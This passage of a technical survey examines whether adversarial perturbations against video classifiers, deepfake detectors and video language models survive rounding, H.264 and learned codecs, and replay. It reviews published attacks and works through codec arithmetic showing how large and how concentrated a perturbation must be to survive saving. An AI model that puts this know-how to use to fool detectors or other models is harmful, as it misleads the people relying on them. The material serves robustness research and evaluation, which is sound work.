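Hussain and colleagues also saved the averaged attacks with H.264. At a quantisation parameter of 40, which is very strong compression, 80.39% of frames still fooled XceptionNet and 90.50% fooled MesoNet.

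These numbers are surprisingly high. At quantisation parameter 40 the step is 64, so an encoder with the usual dead zones rounds inter coefficients below about 53 and intra coefficients below about 43 to zero. A perturbation of 3.3 levels, the average for XceptionNet, can't produce a luma coefficient larger than about 11 in a 4-by-4 block or 23 in an 8-by-8 block. Wherever the encoder predicts the clean picture well, it should therefore remove such a perturbation completely.

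Part of the perturbation may survive in textured areas, where a small change can push a coefficient across a threshold it was already near. Some frames will also have had perturbations well above the average, since the limit was 16 levels. But compression this heavy also removes fine traces of manipulation from the fake face, so a simpler possibility is that the detector relies on those traces and would call the frame real without any attack. We can't tell from the success rates alone how much of the 80% is due to the attack.

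### Attacks that include the codec

*RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2023) describes its perturbations as the first against video classification to withstand compression. But three years earlier, Hussain and colleagues reported high attack success after MJPEG and H.264 compression, against detectors that included a video model. The claim to be first is more plausible for action recognition, where a classifier identifies what a person in a clip is doing.

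The codecs in this attack are neural networks. One network estimates the motion between frames, and others compress the motion and the residual. These codecs also round values, but their designers need gradients to train them, so they have to work around the rounding. An attacker who knows the codec's weights can use gradients in the same way to calculate how changing a pixel affects the decoded frames and, through them, the classifier's score. The attack also takes several frames into account at once, because errors in one decoded frame carry over to the next.

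Chang and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after compression on two collections of short clips, UCF-101 and Jester, when they had full knowledge of the classifier. When they computed the perturbation on a different classifier from the one they were attacking, their attack still did far better than two earlier ones, GeoTrap and U3D. The table gives the ranges across three target classifiers on Jester. A larger codec setting normally gives better picture quality and a larger file.

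| Codec setting | Earlier attacks | RoVISQ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6–11% | 70–74% |
| 512 | 17–24% | 74–78% |
| 1024 | 18–42% | 77–82% |
| 2048 | 32–60% | 81–83% |

The earlier attacks succeeded more often as the codec preserved more detail, while RoVISQ's success rate changed much less. These rates were all measured after compression. Without the matching rates for uncompressed clips, we can't calculate a destruction rate or rule out that some of the gap between RoVISQ and the earlier attacks comes from how well each attack transfers between classifiers.

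RoVISQ's results for classification can't be assumed to hold for H.264 or H.265, the formats in which most people would actually save a clip. Chang and colleagues tested their perturbations on both formats, but measured only picture quality and file size. The perturbations worsened these less than they did with learned codecs, though more than random noise did. The test doesn't show how often a classifier would have erred on the decoded video, because a perturbation can make a codec less efficient without fooling the classifier.

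Chang and colleagues also compressed each frame as a JPEG before it entered the learned codec, a step the attack wasn't designed to handle. The attack's success rate at producing a chosen wrong label on UCF-101 fell from 92–93% to 75–80%, a much smaller drop than for the earlier attacks.

The classification results come from a version of the attack that is also designed to make the compressed video larger. In separate tests on compression alone, this version slightly more than doubled the number of bits while hardly changing picture quality. The extra bits leave more room for the perturbation. An upload platform with a bitrate cap would compress the video harder, and the attack might then lose part of its advantage.

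### Warped frames and flickering light

Another way to survive a codec is to avoid fine additive patterns. DeepSAVA, the attack in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, adds a perturbation to a frame and also shifts its pixels slightly, so the picture looks a little warped. It often needs to alter only one frame in a clip of 40. Against I3D, a common action classifier, altering the first frame of UCF-101 clips worked 10% of the time with a perturbation alone, 30% with warping alone, and 48% with both. When the attack could choose which frame to alter, combining both methods worked almost every time.

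Those rates are for clips that had not gone through a codec. The paper states that warps survive "short video compression" better than additive changes do, but it gives no codec, setting or success rate. The claim is plausible. If a sharp edge separates a dark area at 60 from a bright one at 200, moving the edge by a quarter of a pixel changes the values along it by about 35 levels, which is enough to produce coefficients far above the thresholds of ordinary H.264 settings. An encoder that preserves edges will therefore preserve most of the shift.

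The same example shows why a warp shouldn't be ranked by ε. The warp would exceed a limit of 8 levels, but a viewer might find a slightly displaced edge less noticeable than 8 levels of noise on a plain wall.

At the opposite extreme, a flickering attack adds no pattern within a frame. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021) add the same red, green and blue offsets to every pixel in a frame, and choose new offsets for the next frame. For a 90-frame clip, there are only 270 numbers to adjust. When they tailored the offsets to individual clips, they fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of about 2.6 levels.

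Pony and colleagues' main experiments don't include a codec. A uniform offset survives a codec better than other kinds of change, but compression could still weaken these attacks. The tailored offsets changed by an average of 2.1 levels from one frame to the next. If red, green and blue move together, this changes the brightness coefficient of a 4-by-4 block by about 7.3. At a quantisation parameter of 23, the inter threshold is 7.5, so the encoder would keep the previous frame's brightness and the flicker would weaken. In an 8-by-8 block, the same change produces a coefficient of about 14.5, which is large enough to survive.

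A single flickering pattern meant to work on any clip does not have this problem. It needed an average offset of about 40 levels to fool I3D on 93% of clips, which a viewer can easily see.

Pony and colleagues tested whether flicker still works when filmed. They reproduced the pattern with a coloured LED bulb in a room, filmed a person there, and passed the recording to I3D. In one example, the classifier correctly labelled the action as ironing until the bulb began to flicker, then labelled it as drawing. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on exact pixel values, which helps an attacker, but it doesn't measure what H.264 removes. *NetFlick* later used a similar bulb against learned codecs and the classifiers that process their output.

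### More than one round of encoding

A clip on the internet may go through several encoders. *Research on video adversarial attack with long living cycle* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a perturbation is strongest when first created and fades with repeated encoding and decoding until the attack no longer works. They call this the decay of the perturbation's lifetime.

A second encoding can do less damage than the first. Suppose the first encoding, at parameter 23, stored a coefficient of the perturbation as 9, in an inter block where the encoder predicted the clean picture perfectly. If the second encoder makes the same prediction and uses the same parameter, it stores 9 again, and nothing changes except for small rounding errors. At parameter 25, the step is 11 and the inter threshold is about 9.2, so the coefficient is rounded to zero. Repeated encoding therefore does the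 most harm when the settings change between rounds. Resizing or cropping between rounds has a similar effect, because it moves the picture relative to the encoder's blocks, so coefficients that were exact multiples of a step no longer are.

Zhao and colleagues' own attack searches among whole pixel values and reduces the rounding errors that normalisation causes. They report that it resists video coding better than existing attacks. Whole values can't be enough to achieve this, because H.264 can still erase a change of exactly two levels in a well-predicted block, even though that change needs no rounding. Whole values do ensure that the perturbation reaches the first encoder intact.

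### Why the results don't form a ranking

The studies with detailed success rates differ in almost everything that determines whether an attack survives.

| Study | What it attacked | Compression | What the rates count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | An image classifier | JPEG, alongside blur and noise | Fooled images that recover |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | An image classifier | JPEG at quality 75 | Images with the correct label |
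| Hussain and colleagues | Deepfake detectors | MJPEG and H.264 | Fake frames that pass as real |
| Chang and colleagues | Action classifiers | Learned codecs | Clips with a wrong or chosen label |

Some of the rates can be converted into the share of successes lost to compression. The success rate of Hussain and colleagues' ordinary attack on XceptionNet fell from 99.85% to 58.46%, so it lost about 41% of its successes, or slightly more if compression caused any new ones. For MesoNet, the loss is under 6%. For the JPEG results on OverFeat, it is very roughly 70% at the smallest ε, but accuracy figures don't show which images recovered, so a more precise estimate isn't possible.

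Even after conversion, the stated ε is a poor guide to whether a perturbation will survive. Kurakin and colleagues' single-step attack and Hussain and colleagues' ordinary video attack both had a limit of 16 levels, but the first moved practically every value by the full 16 and the second typically stopped after one. At an ε of 10/255, JPEG restored only a sixth of the accuracy that OverFeat had lost to a single-step attack. With iterative attacks at 16 levels on Inception v3, blur, noise or JPEG could stop up to nine in ten adversarial images from working. This difference probably comes from how the attacks built the perturbations, though comparing ε alone would suggest that larger perturbations survive less well.

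Results with MJPEG are also a poor guide to H.264, even at similar picture quality. MJPEG compresses each frame separately, so a perturbation that changes from frame to frame avoids the losses that prediction between frames causes in H.264. Learned codecs predict between frames, but they lack the kind of fixed thresholds that H.264 encoders use.

The attacked models all predate 2025. As with rounding, the arithmetic still applies to current video language models, but the attack success rates don't, partly because models differ in how they select and resize frames.

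## How large must the maximum perturbation be?

A stated ε is a poor predictor of whether a perturbation survives saving, partly because researchers often quote one number for three different thresholds. The memory threshold is the smallest ε that fools the model while the pixel values are still floating-point numbers. The rounding threshold is the smallest ε at which the change remains after the program rounds the pixel values to whole numbers. The codec threshold is the smallest ε at which any of the change remains after a particular codec compresses the clip at a particular setting.

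The rounding threshold hardly varies. For a sign perturbation, it is half a level for every model, so an attack that moves in whole levels passes it with its first step. The memory threshold depends on the model, the task, the attack and the clip. The codec threshold depends on the quantisation parameter, how well the encoder predicts the picture, and the pattern of the perturbation.

The H.264 coefficient arithmetic gives a lower limit on ε for well-predicted areas. If red, green and blue all move by ε, luma moves by 0.86 × ε, and no coefficient in a 4-by-4 block can exceed about 3.4 × ε. When that is smaller than the inter threshold, the encoder removes the whole luma change. The table ignores luma rounding, and its last column assumes, as in the earlier illustration, that each colour value moves up or down at random.

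| Quantisation parameter | No luma change survives below | A tenth of the luma coefficients survive at |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.1 levels | 4 levels |
| 23 | 2.2 levels | 8 levels |
| 29 | 4.4 levels | 16 levels |
| 35 | 8.7 levels | 32 levels |

Larger blocks have lower limits, since their coefficients can grow larger, and textured areas have no sharp limit at all.

An attack can pass all three thresholds and still fail, because the model receives only the part of the perturbation that survives compression. In the random illustration at parameter 23, an inter block keeps 14% of the full colour pattern at ±8 levels and 31% at ±16. If the model's score responds in proportion to the pattern, what remains has the same effect as a perturbation of about 1.1 or 5 levels in memory. An attack that needs 1 level to fool a model in memory would then need about 8 levels before compression, and one that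 needs 5 would need about 16.

| ε needed in memory | How the clip is saved | What determines the ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 levels | PNG frames | Rounding, which erases sign changes below half a level |
| 8 levels | PNG frames | The model, because rounding matters little at this size |
| 1 level | H.264 at parameter 23, still scene | The codec: about 8 levels for a random pattern |
| 5 levels | H.264 at parameter 23, still scene | Model and codec together: about 16 levels for a random pattern |
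| 4 levels | H.264 at parameter 35, still scene | The codec: at least 8.7 levels for any luma pattern in 4-by-4 blocks |

### A captioning attack at four limits

In *Protecting Your Video Content*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) altered videos so that language models would caption them badly. They wanted to protect videos from developers who use such models to caption videos automatically and then train video generators on the results. Someone who objects to this could alter a clip before publishing it, but publishing involves saving the clip to a file, so the protection is useful only if it survives being saved.

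The tests covered four methods, three models, and 100 videos from each of three public collections, with every video reduced to 8 frames at 5 frames per second. Rambling-F and Rambling-L push the caption away from what the video shows. Mute-S tries to cut captions short, and Mute-N tries to make the model stop before its first word. All four methods used PGD with steps of one level and a default maximum perturbation (ε) of 16 levels. The Rambling methods ran for 200 steps and the Mute methods for up to 500.

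At 16 levels, Mute-N emptied every caption for all three models and all three collections. Random noise at the same limit emptied none, so the effect depended on the direction of the changes as well as their size.

Liu and colleagues then varied ε for one model, Video-LLaMA, on one collection. The table gives the average length of the model's captions, the share that were empty, and their similarity to the collection's own captions, measured with CLIP, a model that compares texts and images.

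| ε in levels | Similarity, Rambling-F | Similarity, Rambling-L | Length, Mute-S | Length, Mute-N | Empty captions, Mute-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.788 | 0.788 | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.704 | 205 | 217 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.641 | 0.682 | 206 | 193 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.606 | 0.650 | 131 | 49 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.583 | 0.609 | 12 | 0 | 100% |

With a maximum perturbation of 2 levels, the Ramblings achieved about half the drop in similarity that they achieved at 16, while the Mutes achieved nothing. A small perturbation can make a caption partly wrong, but Liu and colleagues suspect that slightly raising the probability of stopping isn't enough to make the model stop.

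The averages for Mute-N support this. At 8 levels, 79 of the 100 captions had a length of zero. The overall average was 49, so the other 21 must have averaged about 231, which is as long as a caption for an unaltered video. Each clip seems to have its own threshold, below which the attack barely changes the caption's length. If we assume that an attack that empties a clip's caption at one ε also does so at any larger ε, a tenth of the clips had a threshold of 4 levels or less, about seven tenths had one between 4 and 8, and the remaining fifth had one between 8 and 16.

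The threshold also depends on the question the model is asked. Liu and colleagues computed the perturbation for "What is this video about?" At 16 levels, Mute-N emptied 73% of Video-LLaMA's captions when they instead asked what happens in the video, but only 19% when they asked for a detailed description. Mute-S, which acts on the whole caption rather than just its first word, kept captions short with all three questions.

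### What the storage tests measured

Liu and colleagues also converted their attacked videos from AVI to MKV files, using the lossless FFV1 codec through OpenCV, an image-processing library. All the scores stayed the same to the last printed digit. The model generated its captions with some randomness, so the matching scores suggest that it received identical pixel values from both files.

The conversion to FFV1 therefore didn't damage the perturbation, but it would have preserved any damage done when the program wrote the AVI. The paper doesn't name the AVI's codec, and the file extension doesn't show whether it was lossless, so anyone relying on this result should check how the code that Liu and colleagues released writes the file.

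The scores for the AVI files also match the main results for the same model and collection. Liu and colleagues may have measured all their results on AVI files, in which case the comparison of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels already includes any loss from saving. Or they may have used "AVI" to label results for videos still in memory, in which case they never tested the effect of first saving the videos to a file. Either way, the comparison shows how the attack depends on ε but doesn't isolate the loss from storage.

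The Ramblings worked at 2 levels, so changes that small reached the model in usable form. If the videos were saved to a file first, saving did not erase those changes. Rounding is an even less likely reason for Mute-N's failures at 4 levels, because it moves a value by at most half a level. Mute-N probably needed 8 levels or more mainly because of the model, although a lossy AVI could have weakened its pattern more than it weakened the Ramblings'.

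Separating the causes would require testing each attacked clip at each ε on the floating-point values, after rounding, and after reading the saved file back. If the attack fails on the floating-point values, it hasn't reached the memory threshold. If it works there but fails in a later test, the failure is a storage loss, and the first failed test shows which step caused it.

Another test halved the resolution from 224 by 224 pixels to 112 by 112. Liu and colleagues adapted the attack by shrinking and enlarging the frames during optimisation, so the gradient pointed towards changes that survive resizing. They also adapted it to a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, by applying the filter during optimisation. All these results are for an ε of 16.

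| Test | Similarity, Rambling-F | Similarity, Rambling-L | Length, Mute-S | Empty captions, Mute-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVI or MKV file | 0.583 | 0.609 | 12 | 100% |
| Halved resolution, adapted attack | 0.608 | 0.622 | 32 | 100% |
| Mean filter, adapted attack | 0.610 | 0.640 | 34 | 100% |

Halving the resolution weakened the attacks only modestly. The Ramblings kept roughly nine tenths of their effect on similarity, and captions under Mute-S were still less than a sixth of their normal length. But there are no figures for the unadapted attack, so it isn't clear how much the adaptation helped. The paper calls the halving a compression test, but it involves no quantisation or prediction between frames, the parts of H.264 that remove small changes.

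Using 16 levels also makes the test easier for Mute-N. The attack had succeeded on about four fifths of the clips at 8 levels or less, so most clips had a wide margin at 16. At 8 levels, many clips would be close to their thresholds, and the same resizing might have weakened the attack far more.

### Maximum change and average change

A limit on each value doesn't determine how much a clip changes overall. *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attack by several of the same researchers, controlled the two separately. It limited the change in each value to 16 levels and ran PGD for 1,000 steps of one level. It also added a penalty on the sum of the perturbation's lengths in each frame, which discourages changing a value unless the change helps the attack.

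Li and colleagues varied the limit and found that 32 levels worked best, while the average change stayed the same. They explain that a higher limit allows larger changes to individual pixels, but the penalty then makes the attack change fewer pixels. Without such a penalty, a higher limit would usually raise the average too, so the result doesn't carry over to ordinary PGD.

Their figures show that very different perturbations can have the same average change. Against a model called Video-ChatGPT, the average was 8 levels when the attack altered every frame. It fell to 7, 5, 4 and 2 levels as they restricted the attack to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the frames. Most of that decline comes from counting untouched frames, because the average within the altered frames stayed between about 8 and 10. Against another model, VideoChat, an attack on every frame also averaged 2 levels, but it made small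 changes throughout the clip instead of large changes in a fifth of the frames.

The table applies the earlier random illustration, at parameter 23 with perfect prediction, to three perturbations with an average change of 2 levels. Two of them change only some of the blocks. A codec would treat the three perturbations differently.

| Where the changes are | Maximum change | Average change | Colour pattern kept |
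|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 levels in every block | 2 | 2 | Almost none |
| ±8 levels in a quarter of the blocks | 8 | 2 | 14% |
| ±16 levels in an eighth of the blocks | 16 | 2 | 31% |

If the gradient were spread evenly and the score responded in proportion, all three versions would gain the same amount in memory, because that gain depends on the average change. After compression, the concentrated versions would keep some of the gain, while the even one would lose nearly all of it. However, a patch with changes of 16 levels may be easier to see than faint noise everywhere, and concentration works only if the chosen blocks affect the model's score.

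The published results suggest that they often do. Li and colleagues chose the frames with the most motion. Altering a fifth of the frames reduced the similarity score for Video-ChatGPT's answers by about 29% as much as altering all of them. Completely black frames barely lowered this score, though, so it needs to be interpreted with some caution. It seems to react more to garbled answers than to missing information. A language model graded 33% of answers correct for clean clips, 17% for black ones and 13% for clips with every frame attacked.

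Models often process only some of a clip's frames. When Li and colleagues altered every frame and gave the model a random 40% or 20% of them, similarity still fell well below its level for clean clips. The attack withstood this sampling because any selection contained altered frames. An attack confined to a few frames would be less robust, since the model might skip them.

None of these experiments involves saving the video to disk. Li and colleagues assume that videos go straight into the model, and they expect compression to weaken the attack. Their preference for a limit of 32 therefore concerns the memory threshold, not the size a perturbation needs to survive saving.

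### Changing the meaning with one to four levels

Attacks on vision-language models have commonly used limits of 8 or 16 levels. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tested whether smaller changes are harmless, using a white-box attack that makes a model describe a different scene, chosen in advance. Their main target was Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the new subject, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original was there.

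On 469 pairs of images, the attack achieved complete replacement in 8.7% of cases at a maximum perturbation of 2 levels, 38.2% at 4, 64.4% at 8 and 72% at 16. The model accepted the new subject much more often, in 35% of cases at 2 levels and 81% at 4. On 128 pairs of short videos, the attack achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of cases at 1 level and 63% at 2. The model confirmed the new subject in 70.3% of cases at 1 level and 91% at 2.

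These results are for stored values. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar rounded each finished image to 8 bits and saved it as a PNG at a size the model reads without resizing. They also rounded the attacked video frames and stored them losslessly. With an ε of 1, each colour value in the stored frames changed by at most one level. The attack therefore passed both the rounding threshold and the memory threshold.

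They deliberately left out the codec threshold, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive compression or rescaling. They state that their ε measures how large a perturbation must be to change the meaning, not how large it must be for an attack someone could deploy. At parameter 23, H.264 should remove a 1-level change from a still background, and whatever survived would have to come from textured or moving areas, larger blocks or chroma.

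The results at 1 level and the failure of Mute-N at 2 don't contradict each other, because the attacks had different goals, models and methods. The method alone can make a large difference. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tested their own attack and a second one on the same images and model. The second attack used PGD to make the model produce a given word. Its rate of complete replacement stayed at about 24% from 4 levels to 16, while the rate for their own attack rose from 38% to 72%. Results at different ε values therefore depend on both the attack and the model, and a better attack may succeed at 4 levels even if another fails.

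The researchers attribute the plateau to the PGD attack's objective, which rewards the new word but doesn't suppress the original subject. The stopping rule may also contribute. The attack ended as soon as the model's top prediction matched the intended word, so raising the limit didn't make it continue past that point. It checked the prediction using floating-point values, and Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar warn that passing this check doesn't guarantee success after rounding.

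The videos came from a different collection than the images, which may explain part of the gap between their results. The number of frames doesn't explain it, because at 2 levels the rate of complete replacement stayed between 55% and 63% whether the model was given 4 frames, 20, or a number in between. A single language model judged all the answers, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones. They repeated the image attack on an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, with similar results.

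Attackers who can't see inside the target model usually need a larger maximum perturbation. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations with a small open model and tried them on seven others at an ε of 16. On a benchmark of questions about videos, the scores of two commercial models from 2025 fell by roughly 10% (GPT-4.1 mini, from 1.88 to 1.70) and 13% (Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 1.59 to 1.39). The experiments did not test compression. An attack of this kind may need a large ε just to transfer between models, even when the video isn't compressed.

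### A larger limit or a larger margin

Raising ε is the simplest way to pass any of the three thresholds, but it makes the change easier to see. LPIPS, a common measure of visibility, compares how a neural network represents two pictures and gives 0 for identical ones. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for attacked images at 8 levels. Saving the same images as near-lossless JPEGs gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. A minority of the attacked images looked different on close inspection, so the paper does not claim that the perturbation is invisible.

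At 16 levels, Liu and colleagues measured 0.220 to 0.246 on their videos, more than three times as much. The two papers use different pictures, so ε may not account for the whole gap. Liu and colleagues also asked five people to rate how similar in meaning the clean and attacked videos were in ten pairs, and the average ratings for the four methods ranged from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5. These ratings don't show that the noise went unnoticed, because someone who sees noise all over a clip of a sailing boat can still recognise the boat.

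Experiments that allow larger perturbations also prove less. A model that fails at 16 levels may still be reliable at 4, so a reader told only that "imperceptible" changes fooled it will overestimate the danger. A test meant to represent careful manipulation should therefore report both the smallest ε that still fools the model after the video is saved and the average change.

The alternative is to keep ε the same and push the attack further past the decision boundary. Mute-N, for example, stops once its loss falls below 0.3. If that loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model stops immediately, the attack ends when the probability reaches about 74%. Continuing to a loss of 0.03 would require a probability of 97%. More pixel changes might then approach the limit ε, and some clips might never reach the lower loss.

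Extra margin of this sort helps less if a codec removes the pattern that produced it. Hussain and colleagues addressed this problem more directly in their work on deepfakes by averaging the attack over transformed copies, which improved survival even at the same perturbation size.

An attack can survive better without being easier to notice. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) compares three attacks on systems that find videos from a written query. Seventeen people with a background in adversarial attacks chose the paper's own attack as the least noticeable in 43% of cases, against 39% and 18% for the other two. The same attack held up best overall against JPEG compression and shuffled frames. This suggests that improving a perturbation's pattern can sometimes replace making it larger, though the vote doesn't show at what ε people begin to notice the attacks.

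In a well-predicted 4-by-4 inter block at quantization parameter 23, every luma change under about 2.2 levels disappears, whatever the pattern and however large the margin was in memory. An attacker limited to changes of 1 level would have to raise ε, put the changes in textured areas, or use a file format that keeps them. Above that limit, it makes sense to try a larger margin and a coarser pattern first, and to raise ε only if the saved clip still fails.

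## What must hold for a saved attack to work when it is replayed?

Replaying an adversarial clip means feeding its saved file to a model later. The attack can fail on replay even if the file has not changed. Other software converts the file into the array of numbers that the model receives. If that software or the model has changed since the attack, the perturbation may no longer have the effect the attacker computed.

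### What can change while the file stays the same

The first condition concerns the decoder, because JPEG decoders can return different pixel values from the same image, partly because some use a faster, approximate version of the inverse transform. In *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of such differences, a ResNet-50 classifier trained on images decoded with the Pillow library labelled 76.4% of test images correctly when they were decoded with Pillow or OpenCV, but 75.3% with FFmpeg. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) warns that a single different pixel value could change a prediction. By the earlier margin calculation, this should happen only to inputs almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, but many minimal attacks stop there.

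H.264 decoders must follow the same steps, so they should produce the same luma and chroma. They can still differ in the conversion to red, green and blue, which *MLModelScope* (2020) found to be inconsistent between two common image libraries. Misreading the colour range does more damage. If the loader doesn't stretch the usual luma range of 16 to 235 back to 0 to 255, a uniform change of 8 levels shrinks to 6.9. If it stretches a file that already uses the full range, the change grows to 9.3 levels, but the loader clips everything darker than 16 or brighter than 235, along with any perturbation there.

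The resizing method can matter even more. Suppose a perturbation alternately raises one column of pixels by 8 levels and lowers the next by 8. Halving the width by averaging pairs of columns removes the perturbation completely, while keeping every second column turns it into a uniform change of 8 levels. *SysNoise* tested a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring pixels. The model scored 76.6% with that method and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels. It scored 75.3% with OpenCV's version of bilinear resizing, so the method's name alone isn't enough to reproduce a test. According to *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019), model authors seldom describe their resizing method.

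These scores are for ordinary images. Perturbations often contain finer detail, so changing the decoder or resizing method may affect attacked clips more. Training a model to resist perturbations doesn't solve the problem, since the adversarially trained models in *SysNoise* lost more accuracy than ordinary ones after such changes.

For a saved video attack to work, the program that replays it must also pick frames that contain the attack. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, compared rules that existing test programs use to pick evenly spaced frames. To get 8 frames from a clip of 80, a program that takes the start of each interval picks frames 0, 10, 20, up to 70, while one that takes the midpoint picks 5, 15, 25, up to 75. The two sets share no frames, so an attack confined to one program's frames has no effect in the other.

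Switching between these two rules changed the answers of Qwen2.5-VL, an open video language model, on 23.6% of multiple-choice questions about unaltered clips. Its overall score moved by only 0.7 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled. A changed answer on replay is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation survived, and a steady score doesn't show that the model received the same frames. Using more frames reduced the problem. On one set of questions, moving the starting point changed 24% of answers with 4 frames and still changed 12.4% with 32.

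Other programs sample by time or by content. One setting in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) takes two frames per second, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 96, so a ten-second clip yields 20 frames. Other settings take only the first or the centre frame, or use an algorithm to choose up to 96 informative frames from a pool of 1,000. With a content-based method, the perturbation could affect which frames the model receives. Even a perturbation that covers every frame may be weaker if the model receives a different combination of frames than the attacker used.

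The model can change too. New weights change the gradient that the attack followed, so the replay tests how well the attack transfers to a different model. Even the same weights can behave differently on new hardware. In *SysNoise*, changing how one layer handles edges lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and the combined changes to loading and hardware lowered it by almost 4. Software updates can also rule out an exact replay. While Petrov and Hospedales were running their experiments, the Keras library stopped accepting 224 by 224 pixel images for its Inception models and required 299 by 299. Anyone with images saved at the smaller size had to resize them or keep an older version of Keras.

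A model can give different answers when a test is repeated with identical inputs. When Zhu and colleagues reran their frame-sampling test with the same weights, frames and prompts, 2.3% of Qwen3-VL's answers and 3.7% of Qwen2.5-VL's changed. They attribute this to small variations in how graphics processors carry out the calculations.

Finally, if a platform has transcoded the clip, the replay uses a different file. The platform may also have changed the resolution or frame rate, which affects resizing and frame sampling as well as compression.

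### Testing one stage at a time

A robustness evaluation can separate these effects by testing the same clips at five stages:

1. Run the model on the floating-point frames in memory.
2. Round the frames to whole pixel values and run it again.
3. Save the frames losslessly, reopen the file, compare the pixel values with those from stage 2, and run the model.
4. Save the clip with a lossy codec, noting the encoder version, quality setting and chroma format, then reopen it and run the model.
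5. Transcode that file with stated settings, or upload it and download the platform's copy, and run the model once more.

The evaluator should first keep the decoder, resizing method, frame selection and model fixed, and can then vary them one at a time on the saved files. Unattacked copies of the clips should go through the same stages to show how many errors the processing causes by itself.

The following numbers are invented. A classifier labels 100 clips correctly, and an attacker with an ε of 8 levels accepts any wrong label. The lossless file is H.264 with 4:2:0 chroma. The lossy file is H.264 at CRF 23, and a platform then transcodes the lossy file. The destruction rate follows Kurakin and colleagues' definition and is calculated over the 96 clips that fooled the classifier in memory.

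| Stage | Attack success rate | Original successes that still work | Destruction rate | Unattacked clips misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | 96% | 96 | – | 0 |
| Rounded | 90% | 90 | 6% | 0 |
| Lossless file | 84% | 84 | 13% | 0 |
| Lossy file | 41% | 40 | 58% | 3 |
| Transcoded file | 20% | 19 | 80% | 5 |

Rounding defeats 6 of the 96 successful attacks, and the lossless file defeats 6 more, probably because of the colour conversion. Saving the frames as red, green and blue would test this, because stages 2 and 3 should then match exactly. On the lossy file, the classifier also gets one clip wrong that it had classified correctly in memory. That clip counts towards the success rate of 41% but not towards the destruction rate of 56/96.

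If the evaluator publishes only the 96% figure, readers will expect almost every saved clip to fool the classifier. On the platform, only 20 in 100 attacked clips do. The classifier also misclassifies 5 in 100 unattacked clips there, so the attack adds about 15 errors per 100 clips.

Publishing only the 20% failure rate on saved files makes the classifier look much more robust than it is. It fails on 96 of 100 clips when no value changes by more than 8 levels, and the codec accounts for most of the drop to 20%. The drop would be smaller if the platform switched to a higher bitrate or if an insider could pass frames directly to the model. An attacker could also plan for compression, as Hussain and colleagues did, so the failure rate on saved files could exceed 20%.

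With 100 clips, a rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%, so detecting small differences between codecs or settings requires more clips.

### Replaying one set of attacks on many models

Computing new attacks for every model takes time, so some researchers publish a fixed set of adversarial inputs. The attack library described in *Foolbox* (2017) has a function for replaying such a set. The user supplies original images and a precomputed adversarial candidate for each, and the function tests the model on the candidates.

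In *DAmageNet*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) released 96,020 adversarial images with an average root-mean-square change of about 3.8 levels. Rounding barely reduces a change that large. A later version, described in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020), has 50,000 images made by attacking a single classifier, VGG19. Thirteen undefended classifiers mislabelled more than 85% of them, and five adversarially trained ones mislabelled more than 70%.

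These percentages include images that a classifier would have mislabelled without any attack, so a fair comparison also needs its error rate on the originals. A fixed set can't measure a model's worst-case performance. A new model may do well on the set because it differs from VGG19, even if an attack aimed directly at the new model would succeed every time. Once a set is public, developers can also train on it.

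The choice of original images also affects the results. Petrov and Hospedales used only photographs that all five of their classifiers labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.98. They wanted images far from the decision boundary so that random changes would be less effective. This also makes a stored set easier to reuse. A slightly different decoder or resizing method is unlikely to change the label of such a photograph by itself, so if a classifier gets the attacked version wrong, the perturbation is the most likely reason. All five classifiers also start with no errors, which makes their error rates under attack easier to compare.

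Whether an attack survives storage depends on the margin of the *attacked* image, and that margin is harder to build when the original image starts far from the boundary. Petrov and Hospedales allowed for larger margins by letting their attacks run well past the first wrong label, with changes of up to 100 levels for the gradient sign attacks. They then tested every classifier on the rounded images, with the changes clipped at various limits. For gradient sign attacks computed on two VGG models together, average success across the classifiers, including the attacked ones, was 49% at a limit of 10 levels and 90% at 70.

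Using only confidently labelled images can skew a test of defences. According to *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020), some images are naturally hard to attack, and a dataset with many of them can make a defence look better than it is. A stored set should therefore include the selection rule and the model's confidence on each original.

Storing arrays instead of compressed images avoids some of the replay problems. The system-noise test set in *RobustART* (2021) covers three decoders and seven resizing methods, and stores each image as an array after decoding and resizing, so every user starts from the same pixel values. But arrays fix the input size and skip steps that a real upload would go through, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the threat from files.

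### Rounding and compression as defences

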